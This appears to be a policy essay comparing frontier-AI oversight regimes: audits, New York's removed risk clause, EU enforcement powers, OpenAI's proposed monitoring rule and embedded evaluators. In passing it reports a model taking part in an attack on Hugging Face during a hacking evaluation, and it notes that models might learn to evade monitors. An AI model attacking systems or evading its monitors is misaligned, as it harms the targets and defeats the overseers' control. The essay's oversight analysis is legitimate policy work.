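Audits make breaches much more likely to be discovered. An audit report that finds a breach carries no penalty in itself, but the Attorney General can sue over the breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is little for a large frontier developer.

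### Who pays, and who may audit

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. With about five large developers in the market, an auditor that loses one client might lose a fifth of its income or more. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, when the banks that paid them could switch to a competitor.

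Independent work on frontier models is also expensive, and outsiders may depend on the developer for model access as well as fees. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models in its Hugging Face investigation, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access for free, and METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but an investigator without OpenAI's help would have needed the money and another capable model.

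California decided in September 2026 to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom approved two bills on the subject on 9 September:

- **AB 1405** sets up a public registry. From 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, and an auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry.
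- **SB 813** tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations.

Neither bill requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 states that no company needs one "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in a press release.

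Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028, but California's registry isn't due until a year later. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors had to cover $5 million through their fees, each would pay $250,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small nonprofit with better technical knowledge.

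According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards, and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements. That comparison also supports the Chamber's objection, because financial auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules, while an AI auditor in Illinois will mostly check a company against rules the company wrote.

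### Why an audit can pass a weak framework

Birch, a hypothetical rival to Alder, promises only to assess its models "at times we consider appropriate" and apply "the mitigations we judge proportionate". An Illinois auditor could certify that Birch had complied by confirming that Birch considered the timing appropriate and the mitigations proportionate. The auditor could object if Birch left out a required topic or had no real protocols, and the review of internal controls might also reveal that its safety staff had no authority. But the Act doesn't tell the auditor to judge whether Birch's thresholds and safeguards are good enough.

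Audits may even encourage frameworks like Birch's. In the earlier example, a company made a promise worth $3 million to it because, with a 50 percent chance of being caught in a breach, its expected loss was only $2 million. If an audit raises that chance to 90 percent, the expected loss rises to $3.6 million, more than the promise is worth, and the company leaves it out. Audits will put precise promises under better scrutiny, but companies may make fewer of them.

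An outside expert could instead evaluate the danger itself. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing. Under the proposal, an evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions. It would then publish whether it found the report rigorous and the redactions justified, and whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Such an evaluator could report that Birch's plan didn't protect anyone, even if Birch had honestly followed it.

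The same analysis shows that SB 813 once took a similar approach. The June version would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for auditors. Its advanced standards would have included criteria for whether a system's risk was "appropriate" to its purpose and to the severity of the possible harm. The enacted text includes neither the commission nor such a standard, and only sets criteria for choosing the experts. Technology trade associations had opposed the bill, but the analysis was written before the final cuts, so it can't show who brought them about.

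Two competent evaluators may disagree about how dangerous a model is. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wasn't obvious which standards would be appropriate, and that industry and government would have to experiment to find out. Readers would learn more from a published disagreement than from a certificate of compliance, but publishing it wouldn't oblige the company to change anything.

### The clause New York removed

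The most direct way to address a weak framework is to set a minimum standard in law. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing official approval, but if the state sued, a court could have found that they had judged wrongly.

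SB 53 lets a developer release a model that it found dangerous in its own tests, as long as its framework permits the release and its report is truthful. Under New York's clause, a court could have found the release unlawful even if the developer had carefully followed its framework.

The drawback is uncertainty about what counts as unreasonable. Negligence law often compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would halve a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. If the real chance is 1 in 100,000, the safeguard prevents only $500,000 and looks excessive. Nobody can yet estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so a cautious company might hold back useful models while a bold one might release dangerous models and defend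 its risk estimates later. A court would also be judging the company's decision with hindsight.

Governor Kathy Hochul had the clause removed before the act was finalized. CSIS reports that the signed text also dropped the initial bill's whistleblower protections and its duty to use outside evaluators, which had faced fierce opposition. The final act still requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, with California's definitions and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The agreement Hochul announced in December 2025 would also create an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

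The removal shows fairly precisely where transparency ends and prohibition begins. Both versions required companies to write safety plans and disclose incidents, and neither required a permit. Only the June version let anyone outside the company rule that a truthful, compliant developer had still released something too dangerous. One could call the June clause a conditional ban, since it prohibited a class of releases and left courts to decide which releases it covered.

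Governors seem to have been more reluctant to accept this power than to require extra work from developers. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar bar, and Hochul had the bar removed from New York's bill, but Pritzker signed a law that adds yearly audits to everything California requires. CSIS likewise finds that the heaviest state proposals have failed, while those closer to industry practice have become law. With so few states, though, the pattern could be due as much to the three governors as to the clause itself.

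### The European Commission's powers

The EU has gone furthest in giving a regulator powers over frontier models, though its AI Act does not require approval before release. According to CSIS, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents, and keep them secure. The duty to mitigate fills a gap in SB 53, which only requires a company to describe its approach to mitigation. In the EU, a company with a framework like Birch's could therefore be in breach even if the framework were truthful.

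The duties also cover more models than California's do. They normally begin at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission's AI Office can add a smaller model it considers dangerous. Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, estimates that about fifteen models fell between the two thresholds in May 2026 and three were above California's.

A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the Act's broad wording. A company that signs it promises, among other things, to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. The Code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Industry objected that this requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the Code, said companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The exception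 for companies that can't find suitable experts could become important if few outsiders have the skills to test a frontier model.

Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one has been hurt. California's agency found that the attack on Hugging Face was below its threshold, but an attack like that might well qualify under the Code.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Miles Brundage,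 formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, said California's penalties were weak even compared with Europe's, according to Fortune (2025).

No fine, withdrawal or market restriction under these powers seems to have been reported by the start of December 2026. The powers may still have had an effect, because four months is a short time for an investigation and the Commission can request information without announcing it. There is no evidence yet that they have made a model safer.

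These powers work only if the Commission has staff who understand frontier models as well as their developers do, and is willing to confront large foreign companies. It may also restrict a model that would have done far more good than harm. If a company keeps a model out of Europe, someone elsewhere could still use it to make a pathogen that spreads to Europe.

### OpenAI's request for a monitoring rule

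In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, which would set a narrower minimum standard. In the LinkedIn post making the request, quoted by Engadget, the company called SB 53 an "important foundation" and suggested that state law could become the basis for a national standard.

If California agreed, SB 53 would for the first time require every large developer to take a particular precaution, regardless of its framework. The rule would also close a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, which is that the law sets no minimum for monitoring a model that the public can't use. It would be much easier to apply than New York's clause because no one would have to decide whether a company's model was safe enough.

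A rule requiring monitoring could still cost developers far more than publishing documents. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed. At the same overhead, a developer that spends $300 million a year on computing for reinforcement learning would pay another $60 million. OpenAI had already accepted this cost when it asked for the rule, so a legal duty would mainly burden competitors that hadn't. But the rule would also remove the advantage of being careless, so the uneven burden doesn't make it a bad rule.

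Monitoring achieves little if nobody acts on its warnings. OpenAI's tools flagged suspicious scanning two weeks before the attack, and staff let the evaluation continue. A useful rule would therefore have to specify what a company must do after an alarm, which would again require legislators to decide how much danger justifies stopping a test. A detailed rule could also go out of date, particularly if models learn to evade the monitors it prescribes.

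### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Companies have also offered to accept outside checks without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

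The accord could bring auditors into the largest laboratories before Illinois requires them in 2028. It applies nationwide, which avoids different rules in each state. But a signatory that dismissed its auditor would pay no fine under the accord, and would face legal action only if it misled people about what it had done. Like the Illinois law, the accord also leaves open whether an auditor may criticise the company's standards or only its compliance with them.

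An **embedded evaluator** works inside a company over a long period, so it can see decisions as the company makes them, which yearly audits are too slow to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to the idea in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI. An evaluator inside OpenAI on 27 June could have questioned the decision to continue the hacking test that same day, while an annual auditor might have learned of it only the following winter.

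American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. Their experience suggests that people who work beside a company's staff every day learn a great deal, but the main danger is that they may come to share the company's assumptions. Bank examiners at least answer to a government agency with legal powers, whereas an embedded AI evaluator would be there at the company's invitation, which the company could withdraw after a critical report unless the terms protected the evaluator.

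### When a power becomes a licence

A licence differs from a conditional ban most clearly when officials do nothing. A company that needs a licence must wait until they decide, whereas a company under a conditional ban may go ahead at the risk of a later ruling that it shouldn't have.

| Arrangement | May a company release a model if officials do nothing? | Who can rule that the model is too dangerous? |
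|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Only the company, under its own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, after filing a statement and paying a fee | Only the company |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes, at its own legal risk | A court, afterwards |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission, which can then restrict the model |
| Amodei's proposal of June 2026 | Not without mandatory testing | A regulator, before or after release |

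Illinois's filing requirement is worded like a licence, but it is closer to registering a business than to approving a drug. From January 2027 no large developer "may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the Act gives the agency no power to refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A later legislature could turn the requirement into a licence with a short amendment letting the agency reject filings on safety grounds.

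An audit could similarly become a licence if the law forbade developers to release a model until an auditor had approved it. A private firm hired by the developer would then make the decision, which might be worse than leaving it to an official.

Supporters of disclosure now disagree about how far regulation should go. Amodei, whose company endorsed SB 53 because it avoided prescriptive mandates, wrote in June 2026 that it was time to go "beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fell short, which would in effect be a licensing system. Someone who prefers SB 53's approach could answer that inspectors know how to test aircraft, while the evidence about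 AI that disclosure was meant to produce is still limited.

Most of the sceptics don't object to going beyond transparency requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's act with its bar on unreasonable releases, and Brundage called SB 53 a step forward but wanted stronger minimum risk thresholds and technically robust outside evaluations. On this view, the power to stop a dangerous release is the most important one a law can include. The sceptics have to explain who would set the threshold and what would happen when that person got it wrong. A general standard such as "unreasonable risk" leaves a judge to decide where the threshold lies.

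Those who think the laws already go too far would see these additions as leading to a licence, even if no statute mentioned one. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2025 that even SB 53 risked squeezing out start-ups and entrenching the biggest companies, according to Fortune. SB 813 gives this worry some basis. It makes a completed audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so lawyers and insurers may press developers to get one even though the audit is voluntary under the bill. Still, a company could refuse an insurer's demand and pay more, an option it wouldn't have if the law required a licence.

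The federal government, which opposes strict state laws, has itself come close to licensing AI models. After Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order under which models would be released once "they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The order that Trump signed in June only invited companies to give the government access before release. On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block people who weren't American citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It did so without an AI licensing law or the published criteria that such a law would normally contain.
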